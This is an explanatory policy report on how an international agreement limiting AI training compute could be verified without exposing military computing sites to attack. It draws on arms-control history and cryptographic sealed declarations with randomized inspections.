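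Computing sites far too small to see from orbit can still be useful to an army. In 2025 the Chinese company Chang Guang Satellite Technology reported that it had trained a model to analyze satellite images on 16 Nvidia A800s, a chip older and slower than the H100. Those chips fit in a couple of servers, which no satellite could have detected. The model can pick out aircraft, warships and military installations, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*, and the company has said that its technology helps compile a worldwide database of military targets. Chang Guang also sold a satellite to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who reportedly used it to watch American bases that they attacked in March 2026. There is no evidence that the model played any part in those attacks (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*).

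### Knowing the place without knowing the use

A rival that has found the building often still doesn't know who uses the computers or what for. The cooling at Horinger showed which zones were meant for AI, and outside observation seldom reveals much more than that. Training and inference halls look alike, and the data traffic that would identify a large training run stays on the site's internal network. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the layout of a hall's foundations may show how many rows of computers it will hold, but the foundations are visible only during construction, before the roof is on.

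Heat-sensing satellites have the same limitation. SatVu, a London company, launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish details 3.5 meters across. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that the company's images reveal when a data center starts operating. SatVu is selling these images, but its claim is plausible, since the space news site Payload reported that an image from SatVu's previous satellite showed the heat of a working cryptocurrency mine in Texas. Heat shows that computers are running, but a cryptocurrency mine gives off plenty of it without doing any AI work.

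Epoch AI's page on the Omaha site estimates its power, its cost and the types of chips inside, but lists the user only as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon rent computers to AI developers, often under contracts that keep secret which customer uses which building. If an armed force rented a few halls on a commercial campus, the campus would look the same from above.

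Outsiders who learn what a site is for usually learn it from people. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. The information came from people familiar with the project. Satellite images can show the finished buildings, but not whether DeepSeek keeps to that plan.

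An army can therefore keep a site's function secret for years after its location is known, although the 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers suggest that secrecy about function alone won't protect the building from attack.

### What a declaration would add

Declaring the address of a gigawatt campus gives an adversary almost no new information. Anyone can already look up Colossus 2 on Epoch's map, and the US Army has announced data centers it plans to build. Naming the users of each hall, or letting inspectors work them out during a visit, could do more harm. An agreement could ask for the addresses of large sites but not the names of their users, and the army would be little worse off.

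An official list of sites can also confirm that a building is a data center when a rival only suspects it. Without that confirmation, the rival may hesitate to use a missile on the building. Confirmation matters most for sites around 10 megawatts, where the rival may have many candidates, and least for the biggest sites, about which there is little doubt.

If the United States and China exchanged complete lists of their sites, they would not give up equal amounts of secrecy. Epoch's map still consists mostly of American sites, probably in part because American local governments put so many permits online. The United States would therefore mostly be repeating what China could find on the internet, while China might be revealing sites that appear in no public record. American intelligence may already know of those sites, but China can't be sure and could reasonably ask for something in return.

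Small and mobile hardware would lose the most secrecy if its location were disclosed. Chang Guang plans to photograph any point on Earth every ten minutes, which might one day make it possible to follow a truck from a known depot. For now, a registry of this hardware's current positions would give a rival information it could hardly get any other way.

Satellites that fail to find such hardware for an attacker also fail to find it for an inspector, and a verifier cannot simply ignore it. One container would need 79 years for the training run in the example, but 300 containers with good enough links between them would need 96 days. Some proposals would also regulate much smaller amounts of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and 16 H100s draw about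 as much power as a few household ovens.

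## The trade-off between transparency and security

Satellites and spies miss much of an army's smaller hardware, so a verifier needs the army's cooperation to account for it. The army may refuse even if it has nothing forbidden to hide, because anything it reveals could also help an attacker. Governments faced the same problem when they negotiated over warships, nuclear tests and missiles. Some of those talks succeeded and others failed, and comparing them gives some idea of when a compromise is possible.

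### When an agreement is possible

The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states pay so much to compete when an agreement to hold back would often leave both sides better off. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat. The two political scientists think this cannot be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side look. Their own explanation has six steps:

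1. Two rivals would both be better off with an agreement to limit arms than with an arms race or a war.
2. Each will keep to the limit only if the other would probably catch it cheating.
3. If satellites and spies cannot catch enough cheating, the rivals have to give each other access, for example through inspections or reports.
4. Access that exposes cheating can also expose weaknesses that matter in a war or an arms race.
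5. A state that learns enough about its rival's weaknesses gains more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement.
6. An agreement therefore needs a level of access that is high enough to deter cheating and low enough that exploiting it does not pay. If no such level exists, the rivals cannot agree, even though both want restraint.

Coe and Vaynman measure transparency as the chance that the verifier detects an attempt to cheat within a given period. Let L be the lowest chance that deters cheating, and U the highest chance that the prover can safely allow. An agreement that relies on access is possible only if L ≤ U.

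The lower limit depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Suppose a secret project costs k per period and has a chance q of succeeding in that period. Success is worth G more to the cheat than getting caught. By keeping the agreement it earns concessions worth R, which it loses if the verifier catches it or if the project succeeds and everyone sees the result. If d is the chance of detecting a project that has not yet succeeded, cheating does not pay as long as

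[q + d(1 − q)] × R ≥ qG − k

This is Coe and Vaynman's condition without their discount for future gains. If q is 10%, k is 2, R is 20 and G is 100, the right side is 8 and d has to be at least one third. Raising G, the value of success, to 150 raises the minimum d to 61%. The minimum is also higher if the project can succeed faster. In the running example, 30,000 hidden chips would finish a forbidden training run six times as fast as 5,000, so the verifier would have far less time to find them.

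The upper limit depends on what the verifier could gain by attacking. Suppose the United States would consider a strike on China's 20 military computing sites worthwhile only if it expected fewer than 15 of them to survive. In the earlier example, the attacker has 20 weapons, each with an 80% chance of destroying what it hits. If the attacker has to choose among 64 possible positions, 15 sites survive on average. China could therefore accept any check that leaves at least 64 possible positions. The table applies this limit to four kinds of access, using detection chances invented for illustration.

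| What China allows | Chance of detecting a secret run | Positions the attacker cannot tell apart | Sites surviving, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declared national total | 10% | 200 | 18.4 |
| Addresses of civilian data centers only | 20% | 100 | 16.8 |
| Visits to a sample of military sites | 50% | 40 | 12 |
| A full registry with inspections | 90% | 20 | 4 |

If L is one third, the first two kinds of access allow too little detection, and under the other two, too few sites would survive an attack. If these are the only choices, the two governments cannot agree. Even the list of civilian addresses does some harm, because an attacker can use it to rule out those addresses.

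Measures unrelated to verification can change this result. If China hardened its sites so that each weapon had only a 40% chance of success, 32 possible positions would be enough for 15 sites to survive. The sample visits would then be acceptable, because they leave 40 positions.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if access revealed nothing except whether the other side was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The verifier would see any violation as it began and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Until then, both sides would save the cost of competing. This assumes that the verifier can react before a violation gets very far. Annual inspections of computing sites would not meet that assumption, because a 96-day training run could begin and end between two visits.

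Coe and Vaynman's main results still hold in their online appendix, where both sides can arm, as the United States and China can. But the condition only matters if both sides want restraint. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that technical work on verification achieves little until both sides are seriously open to a deal. A country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race might reject a deal even if compliance could be verified perfectly.

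In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and journalists could see it. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, which France insisted on. Britain refused them, although it had nothing forbidden to hide. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". The powers never agreed on limits for armies and air forces.

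A gigawatt data center is about as conspicuous as a battleship under construction, while smaller military hardware is more like Britain's stocks. But inspectors in Britain would have found the secret while looking for something else, whereas a registry of military chips would consist of the secret information itself.

### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests for more than four years. They could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside a country, but their seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three visits a year while the United States asked for seven.

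The United States had once asked for 20 inspections a year, meant to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). That implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, they would have had a 7% chance of catching a single secret test with seven visits and a 3% chance with three. If ten of the 100 tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would have been 53% with seven visits and 27% with three. Inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, so the real chances were presumably higher. Still, neither seven nor three visits would have given much assurance of catching a state that wanted to test only once.

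There is good evidence that the Soviet side worried about espionage. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department history, reports that Khrushchev often said more than three inspections would amount to spying. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to a July 1962 message quoted in the Office of the Historian's *200. Editorial Note*. Thompson did not think this was Khrushchev's only concern.

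Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site, as long as they could confirm that they had arrived at the right place. He also admitted that a suspicious tremor might come from the site of a "highly sensitive defense installation". He called this "a real problem" and hoped for some arrangement, but did not say what it would be. The same problem would arise if evidence of a forbidden training run pointed to a secret base where an army kept chips.

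In July 1963 Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept any inspections, even the two or three he had agreed to before. He would still allow unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, according to Harriman's report in the Office of the Historian's *197. Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. As Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, the treaty covered the tests that each side could detect for itself.

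The theory explains the dispute over the numbers less well. If the Soviet Union could safely admit inspectors three times a year, four more visits seem unlikely to have exposed a decisive weakness. Kennedy was willing to consider six visits or even five. The dispute arose partly from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American diplomat's offer of two to four visits, but the diplomat insisted he had said eight to ten.

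Domestic politics also limited what Kennedy could offer, because the Senate would have to approve any treaty and his military chiefs were deeply skeptical of a ban. Coe and Vaynman argue that hawks have this much influence only because adequate monitoring is usually too dangerous to accept. That may be true of senators who feared Soviet cheating, but the military chiefs wanted to go on testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons. They would have had that reason to oppose a comprehensive ban even if the monitoring had been perfect.

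The Americans also misjudged how much access they needed. During the talks they produced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than an international group of experts had concluded in 1958. Burr and Montford note that this suggestion turned out to be wrong. Such a mistake raises L and can rule out an agreement that would have worked. Negotiators of a compute agreement could make the same mistake, because estimates of how easily a state could hide a data center vary widely.

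### Inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and American officials concluded that it still had something to hide. Iraq had suspended the programs by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, although it planned to restart the work once sanctions ended.

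Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared for his life. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Inspectors had good reason to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could have learned how to get past his guards.

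Iraq's fear of inspections is well documented. In recordings seized after the invasion, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces, the Special Security Office or similarly sensitive places.

Coe and Vaynman state as fact that the CIA penetrated inspection teams, but write only that it "reportedly" used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters and other opponents of Saddam. His obstruction makes sense even if that report is wrong, because he only had to believe that the inspections could be used against him.

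Some American intelligence analysts suggested that he might be obstructing inspectors to protect his regime, but senior officials treated the obstruction as evidence of weapons. If an army turned inspectors away from a computing site, the other government might likewise take this as evidence of a secret training run and prepare for it, even if there was none.

Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. This seems too strong. A government that planned to resume its weapons programs had another reason to resist permanent inspections, and a United States that wanted Saddam gone might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed. But the case does show that a state can refuse access to hide something different from what the inspectors are looking for.

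### Where AI chips fit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies on two scales to find which make the problem worst. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, a verifier needs more access, which raises L. The second, integration, is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. When it is high, inspectors see more that does not concern them, which lowers U. The table gives examples of each combination and the outcomes of attempts to control them.

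| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships, combat aircraft, armored vehicles: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination at the bottom right a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. They expect AI to fall there too and describe the obstacles to controlling it as insurmountable, but they have AI software in mind. Their criteria can still be applied to chips, although they exclude components such as microprocessors from their data because a processor is not a weapon in itself.

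Military AI chips are very hard to distinguish from civilian ones. An H100 that runs a targeting model is physically the same as one that serves a bank, and it comes from the same factory. Converting it from civilian to military work means loading different software. AI chips are also highly integrated, because businesses throughout the economy use them and armies are finding more uses for them. They therefore appear to belong in the dead zone.

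The agreement in the running example limits large training runs, whoever carries them out, so the verifier does not have to tell soldiers from civilians. Integration also varies from site to site. Like a uranium enrichment plant, a campus built to train the largest models is expensive and rare, and it may do little else. States accepted inspections of their nuclear plants partly because a visitor would learn little there about the rest of their forces. In 1967 an American official observed that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities without permission but could seldom tell what went on inside them, and the same is true of large data centers today. An inspector who came to count chips at an air base or a command post, however, would see the base as well. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with the thing that inspectors need to check.

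A technology can also move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their long-range missiles, but they agreed to limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had become easier to recognize, because armies kept them in underground silos while civilian space rockets grew larger and used well-known launch sites. If they are right, governments could make AI chips easier to verify by building and housing military and large-scale training hardware differently.

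For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. Observers can often see the effects of an action, such as an attack, without inspecting anything. But they can respond only after the damage is done. For a forbidden training run, that would mean waiting until someone used the finished model.

### How better analysis can make agreement harder

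AI could help verify agreements, since better software can extract more evidence of cheating from less data. But Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that AI also makes disclosure more dangerous. He considers an agreement much like the one in the running example, where a monitor checking a declaration might ask how many chips a site has, how busy they are and how much data moves between them. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power for an emergency and which facilities support national-security work.

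A single answer may be harmless, but an analyst can combine a series of them with satellite images, electricity consumption and job advertisements. Suppose each monthly report lets the analyst rule out a tenth of the remaining positions where China's 20 military sites might be. The original 200 positions shrink to 180 after the first report and to 63 after the eleventh, below the 64 that China needs in the example. If better software rules out a fifth each time, the number falls below 64 after the sixth report. Moving the hardware would restore some of the secrecy. But the analyst can keep the old reports and study them again with future software, so China has to guess how much they will reveal in ten years.

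Daley describes a possible feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences shares less data, so the other side is less sure that it is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement point to this doubt and demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder.

He offers no measurements of the loop's strength. Better software also finds more cheating in the same data, so a verifier could ask for less data, and either effect might be larger. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensing to help overall, because a state that can see enough from outside doesn't need access. This is true of very large sites, but it is less reassuring for an army with hidden hardware, since a satellite good enough to replace the inspector would also be good enough to find targets.

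As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability. Each channel that carries information to the verifier should separate the proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether this would work for large AI clusters against a hostile state. He accepts that some information will always leak, and expects filterability to slow the loop but not stop it.

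### Changing the method

The condition may still hold for compute, because the two limits depend on the method of checking as well as on the chips. A check would involve no trade-off if it showed whether a state was complying and revealed nothing else, or only things the other side's spies already knew. Inspectors have usually seen more than they needed because no narrower method was available.

The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how much the verification method can matter. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not track them. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept such inspections of their own plants either. The negotiators then agreed on a narrower scheme. Inspectors would monitor one production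 plant with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both governments knew the scheme might miss some violations, but they thought it would catch enough.

According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass the armed forces without weakening them. A civilian government deciding which computing sites are too secret to inspect should probably ask its own generals whether inspections would weaken the armed forces or only embarrass them.

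In the earlier table, a comparable improvement would be a method that detected half of all secret runs but left the attacker with 100 positions. It would satisfy both limits, whereas the visits with the same detection rate left only 40 positions. One way to do this is to check the hardware thoroughly and then hide where it goes, for example by sealing it in containers that the owner moves afterwards. Missile treaties are precedents for counting weapons without publishing all their positions, and inspectors can agree to rules that keep unrelated equipment out of sight.

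Coe and Vaynman also suggest having a third party carry out the inspections and tell each government only whether the other was complying. This would remove the trade-off if both governments trusted the inspectors to report accurately on compliance and keep everything else secret. The reports about UNSCOM make that secrecy hard to promise. A third party that knew where both countries kept their military chips would also be a very attractive target for spies.

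The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the terms of the agreement. Holding a state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because one extra weapon changes much less when there are already 100. The same reasoning favors a high threshold for training runs. If the limit in the running example were 10^27 operations instead of 10^26, the 30,000 hidden chips would need more than two and a half years to reach it, and the verifier could manage with less access. However, both countries could then legally train much larger models. By contrast, proposals to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s would bring nearly all of an army's AI hardware within the inspectors' reach.

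## Counting hardware without publishing where it is

A government can let a rival count its weapons without revealing where they are. American planners devised a way to do this for missiles in the late 1970s, and an arms treaty later did it for missiles on trucks. Cryptographers have since developed a way to seal a list of sites and reveal its entries one at a time. The same methods could confirm much of a declaration about AI chips while exposing few addresses, but they would cover only chips on the list.

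### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

In 1979 Jimmy Carter's administration decided to hide the MX, a new intercontinental missile with several warheads, in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 study for Congress, describes a plan for 200 missiles and 4,600 concrete shelters. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, spaced about a mile apart, and would occupy one while decoys occupied the other 22.

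The number of shelters follows from the arithmetic used earlier for an army's 20 computing sites. If the Soviet Union fired 2,700 warheads at the 4,600 shelters, each with an 85% chance of destroying one, about 100 of the 200 missiles would survive (200 × (1 − 0.85 × 2,700 ÷ 4,600)). If it knew which shelters held the missiles, 200 warheads would leave only 30.

The decoys had to match the missiles in more than appearance. The Office of Technology Assessment lists ten kinds of physical signatures that could give a missile away, including its magnetic field, the heat of its electrical equipment and the slight tilt of the ground under its weight. Each decoy would weigh 500,000 pounds, as much as a missile with its launcher. A huge truck would stop at every shelter in the cluster and either unload the missile or pretend to. In 1981 nobody knew whether this would work. Engineers might disguise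 dozens of signatures and overlook one, and the United States might never learn that the Soviet Union had found it.

Soviet satellites also had to be able to confirm that there were only 200 missiles. Workers would assemble each missile slowly in an open area, then take it to its cluster in a special vehicle along the only connecting road. Earth barriers around the clusters would make it obvious if anyone later moved a missile in or out.

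As a second check, crews could open the shelters. They would first move the missile to the cluster's maintenance building, without showing which shelter it came from, and leave a decoy in each of the 23 shelters. They would then clear five feet of earth from each roof and remove two concrete plugs. For two days, satellites could look through the holes, and through matching gaps in the decoys, to confirm that no shelter held a missile. The crews would then close the roofs and return the missile to one of the shelters. The seven-day procedure would show that the cluster had no extra missiles, and it would reveal the missile's location only while it was in the maintenance building.

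GAO, Congress's auditing office, thought in 1981 that the roof openings were probably unnecessary, because the main counting method should already detect extra missiles. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of the same congressional study, gives a possible reason for including them. American negotiators would want every counting procedure to apply to a future Soviet copy of the system. They would have to propose some procedures they could give up in bargaining in order to keep the essential ones.

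The chapter also points out that the shelters themselves are a danger, because a state with 200 missiles and 4,600 shelters has room for 4,400 more missiles. It could fill the empty shelters quickly after leaving the treaty, or sneak missiles in before then, and satellites would have trouble finding them once they were inside. Empty data halls with working power connections would create the same problem for an agreement on chips.

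No one tried the scheme. Ronald Reagan's administration dropped the shelters in October 1981. According to Zwart (2012), the program shrank to 50 missiles in existing, vulnerable silos after years of disputes over strategy, money and arms control, including a struggle between Reagan and opponents of the missile in Congress. SALT II, the treaty that the openings were meant to serve, also stalled when Carter asked the Senate to postpone debate on it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The two governments had not agreed on what to count, because the Soviet Union regarded every shelter as a missile launcher.

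Computing sites are harder to imitate than missile shelters. The equipment in an MX shelter would have drawn 10 to 20 kilowatts, which a dummy load could reproduce cheaply. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, at least 500 times as much. At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, using electric heaters to draw that much power would cost $4.4 million a year for each decoy site. Hiding military chips among commercial data centers would be cheaper, because those centers use the power anyway, but an enemy might then bomb them as well.

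The MX plan also depended on how many weapons the other side had. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that keeping 100 missiles safe from 7,000 warheads would take 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles, and the cost to the year 2000 would rise from $43 billion to about $60 billion. The United States therefore wanted the Soviet Union to accept a limit on warheads, which would have given Soviet negotiators a strong bargaining position. A compute agreement would not limit the missiles and drones that threaten data centers, so an army would have to estimate how many positions it would need in ten years.

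### Mobile missiles under START

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) covered road-mobile missiles that were already deployed. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads, with at most 1,100 on mobile intercontinental missiles (US State Department, *START Treaty*). Each road-mobile launcher belonged to a small declared base inside a much larger deployment area. Governments reported the coordinates of their facilities and deployment areas and gave a unique identifier for each mobile missile (US State Department, *Notification Protocol*). Each government could also ask the other to move the launchers at a chosen base into the open so that satellites could count them.

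The rival therefore knew exactly where launchers were at home but only roughly where they were in the field. An army could accept this because it expected to send the launchers out before a war, which would make the published coordinates useless. In the earlier example, an enemy with exact but outdated coordinates for half of the 20 sites destroyed only eight.

In addition to displays, the treaty allowed the United States to monitor Russian production of mobile missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and allowed each side to check the other's data through inspections. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* also allowed no more than 30 vehicles for carrying and loading road-mobile missiles, which made it harder to bring hidden missiles into use quickly.

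START expired at the end of its term in December 2009. The United States and Russia signed its successor, New START, on April 8, 2010. New START's rules for monitoring mobile missiles differ from START's, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes.

An army could treat containers of AI chips similarly, declaring a depot and a large area in which they may move. Satellites can recognize a missile launcher, but a container with 100 H100s looks much like a refrigerated one, so inspectors would have to open the doors. A list that stays sealed is more useful for large data centers, which can't move.

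The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, combines such a list with the old idea of showing empty shelters. In one of its cases, a state without a treaty partner promises to limit its silo-based missiles and seals a declaration of its silos. Public random numbers then determine which silos it must show to be empty, and satellites observe them. Because the state does not choose the silos, it cannot show only those it has prepared in advance.

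### A sealed declaration, opened one entry at a time

Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, published in 2019, worked out the sealing for North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korean nuclear sites early in any negotiations. North Korea had reason to fear that the talks would collapse and leave the Americans with a list of targets. Under their scheme, North Korea writes the whole list at the start but reveals it gradually:

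1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with points roughly a mile apart. This gives 151,200 points.
2. It writes an entry for every point. Most entries state that nothing is there, since the researchers expected only 100 to 200 sites. An entry for a real site gives its type, coordinates and status. It also contains a secret random number from North Korea and another number supplied by the United States, which proves that the entry is not older than that number.
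3. A hash function turns each entry into a short code of fixed length, such as 256 bits. The same entry always produces the same code, and changing one character produces a completely different one. In practice nobody can work out the entry from the code or find a second entry with the same code.
4. North Korea joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one code is left. With this many points it takes 18 levels.
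5. It gives only this last code to the United States. The code is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the whole declaration without revealing any of it. It would fit on a slip of paper.
6. To open an entry, North Korea hands over its text, its random number and the 18 codes needed to recalculate the last code. If the result matches, the entry was in the original declaration, and the United States has learned nothing about the other sites.
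7. Inspectors go to the site and check that the entry is true.

The most sensitive details can stay sealed for longer. In the researchers' example, the number of warheads and the amount of plutonium are in a second layer, and the entry contains only that layer's code. North Korea could first admit that a storage site exists, and then open the second layer just before the inspectors arrive.

Philippe and colleagues also explain what happens if the United States suspects that a site is missing from the declaration. The United States names the coordinates, and North Korea opens the entry for that point. If the site is listed, the inspectors can wait until it is due for inspection. If it isn't, they have to make a special visit to check for forbidden activity. The risk of such a visit gives North Korea a reason to list every site.

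Each such challenge also gives the challenger information. Challenging random places would be pointless, because with 200 sites on 151,200 points only one challenge in 756 would find a site. But an intelligence agency with fifty suspicious buildings could use its challenges to confirm which of them are worth attacking, so an agreement would have to ration challenges.

A mathematical breakthrough could undermine the scheme in two ways. If someone learned to work backwards from codes to entries, the entries would no longer be secret. If North Korea learned to produce two entries with the same code, it could decide later which one to show. Researchers have already produced two inputs with the same code using SHA-1, an older hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting each government propose a function it trusts and combining them, so that the scheme stays secure as long as one of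 the functions does. This protects better against cheating than against later decoding, since the United States could keep the codes for decades and try to decode them with better methods. The location of an underground command post would probably still be sensitive by then, though that of a secret warehouse may not be.

### Why every entry needs a random number

Hash functions are public, so anyone can guess an entry, hash the guess and see whether the code matches. Suppose a government sealed only a site's position to the nearest 10 meters. The world's land covers about 149 million square kilometers, or roughly 1.5 trillion 10-meter squares. At a billion guesses a second, which one modern graphics card can manage, a rival could try all of them in 25 minutes. If the rival knew the site was in China, it would need about a minute and a half.

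Adding more facts to the entry doesn't help much. If the entry also gave the number of chips, anywhere from 1 to 10,000, there would be 10,000 times as many possibilities. One graphics card would need 172 days to try them all, but a government can buy 172 cards and finish in one day.

A random 256-bit number has about 10^77 possible values. A billion cards guessing for ten billion years would try fewer than 10^36 of them. The prover has to generate the number and keep it secret until it opens the entry. The verifier's own number shows when the entry was written but adds no secrecy, because the verifier knows it.

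Each entry also needs its own random number. If all entries shared one, opening the first entry would reveal it, and the rival could guess the other positions as before. Entries for empty land need random numbers too, because to open one entry, the prover has to hand over the code of the entry next to it. If every empty entry had the same code, the rival would recognize it and could tell whether the neighboring point was occupied.

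### Checking 200 computing sites

China could seal a declaration of its data centers in the same way. Suppose China has a million AI chips at 200 sites, 20 of them military. Each entry in the declaration would give a site's location, its number of chips and their serial numbers.

Before anyone opens an entry, China could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the sealed numbers add up to a million. Such a proof convinces the other side that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine these proofs with sealed records to show that a country is complying with treaty limits on warheads. But the proof only confirms what the records contain, so the sum would still come out right if an entry listed 1,000 chips and the building held 6,000.

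Someone therefore has to visit some of the sites. Suppose 10 of the 200 are in breach, for example because they hold more chips than their entries state. A public random draw picks 20 entries, China opens them, and inspectors arrive before anyone can clear the buildings. The chance that all 20 are honest sites is

(180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × … × (171 ÷ 191) ≈ 34%

The inspectors therefore have about a 66% chance of catching at least one breach, and China has revealed a tenth of its locations. The table shows how that chance changes with the number of sites opened and the number in breach.

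| Sites opened, out of 200 | Locations exposed | 10 sites in breach | 6 sites in breach | 1 site in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 41% | 27% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 66% | 47% | 10% |
| 40 | 20% | 90% | 74% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | over 99% | 99% | 50% |

The draw has to be random. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose the order itself and begin with sites the Americans already know, but a cheating state that chose the order would open the 190 honest sites first. The figures also assume that inspectors recognize every breach they encounter. If they missed half of them, 20 visits would give only about a 40% chance of detecting a breach.

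The last two columns matter most for AI, because a cheat can put its hidden chips in a few places. The 30,000 hidden chips in the running example fit into six sites of 5,000. If they were all at one site, 20 visits would have only a one-in-ten chance of finding it. A hidden nuclear arsenal could also be at one site, but chips are more useful together in one hall than scattered across the country.

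The verifier is more likely to inspect a large site if it draws chips instead of sites. If a declared site holds 30,000 of the million chips, each draw has a 3% chance of picking one of them. Twenty draws then have a 46% chance of leading to that site, instead of 10%, and expose at most 20 locations. This helps catch a site that declares its chips honestly and uses them for something forbidden, but not one that declares only a few of its chips, because that site is no more likely to be drawn than a small one. Satellites can help in that case, since 30,000 chips need far more cooling than 1,000.

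### Repeated rounds and moving hardware

One round of inspections provides little assurance, since a state can start cheating the day after the inspectors leave. But if the hardware stays where it is, every round reveals more of its locations. After ten rounds of 20 addresses each, the verifier would have the complete list that the sealing was supposed to keep secret.

To see how much this harms the army, assume pessimistically that the enemy has already found all 200 sites with satellites and that a visit reveals whether a site is military. Each round then exposes two of the 20 military sites on average. An enemy with 20 weapons, each with an 80% chance of success, would fire two at each exposed military site and spread the rest among the uninspected sites.

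| Rounds of 20 openings | Breach found, if nothing moves | Military sites surviving, if nothing moves | Breach found, if exposed hardware moves | Military sites surviving, if exposed hardware moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 16.8 | 66% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 90% | 15.2 | 88% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 97% | 13.6 | 96% | 16.8 |

The probabilities assume that ten sites stay in breach throughout. In the last two columns, the army moves whatever each round exposes to places the enemy can't identify, and the next round again draws from 200 sites. The number of survivors falls to 16.8 after each round and returns to 18.4 after the move.

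The earlier example of the conflict between transparency and security required at least a one-third chance of detection and at least 15 surviving sites. None of the four kinds of access in that example met both conditions, but one or two rounds of sealed sampling do, even if the army moves no hardware. But if only one site is in breach, two rounds have only a 20% chance of finding it. The verifier would have to open 67 sites for a one-third chance, and fewer than 15 military sites would then survive unless the army moved its hardware.

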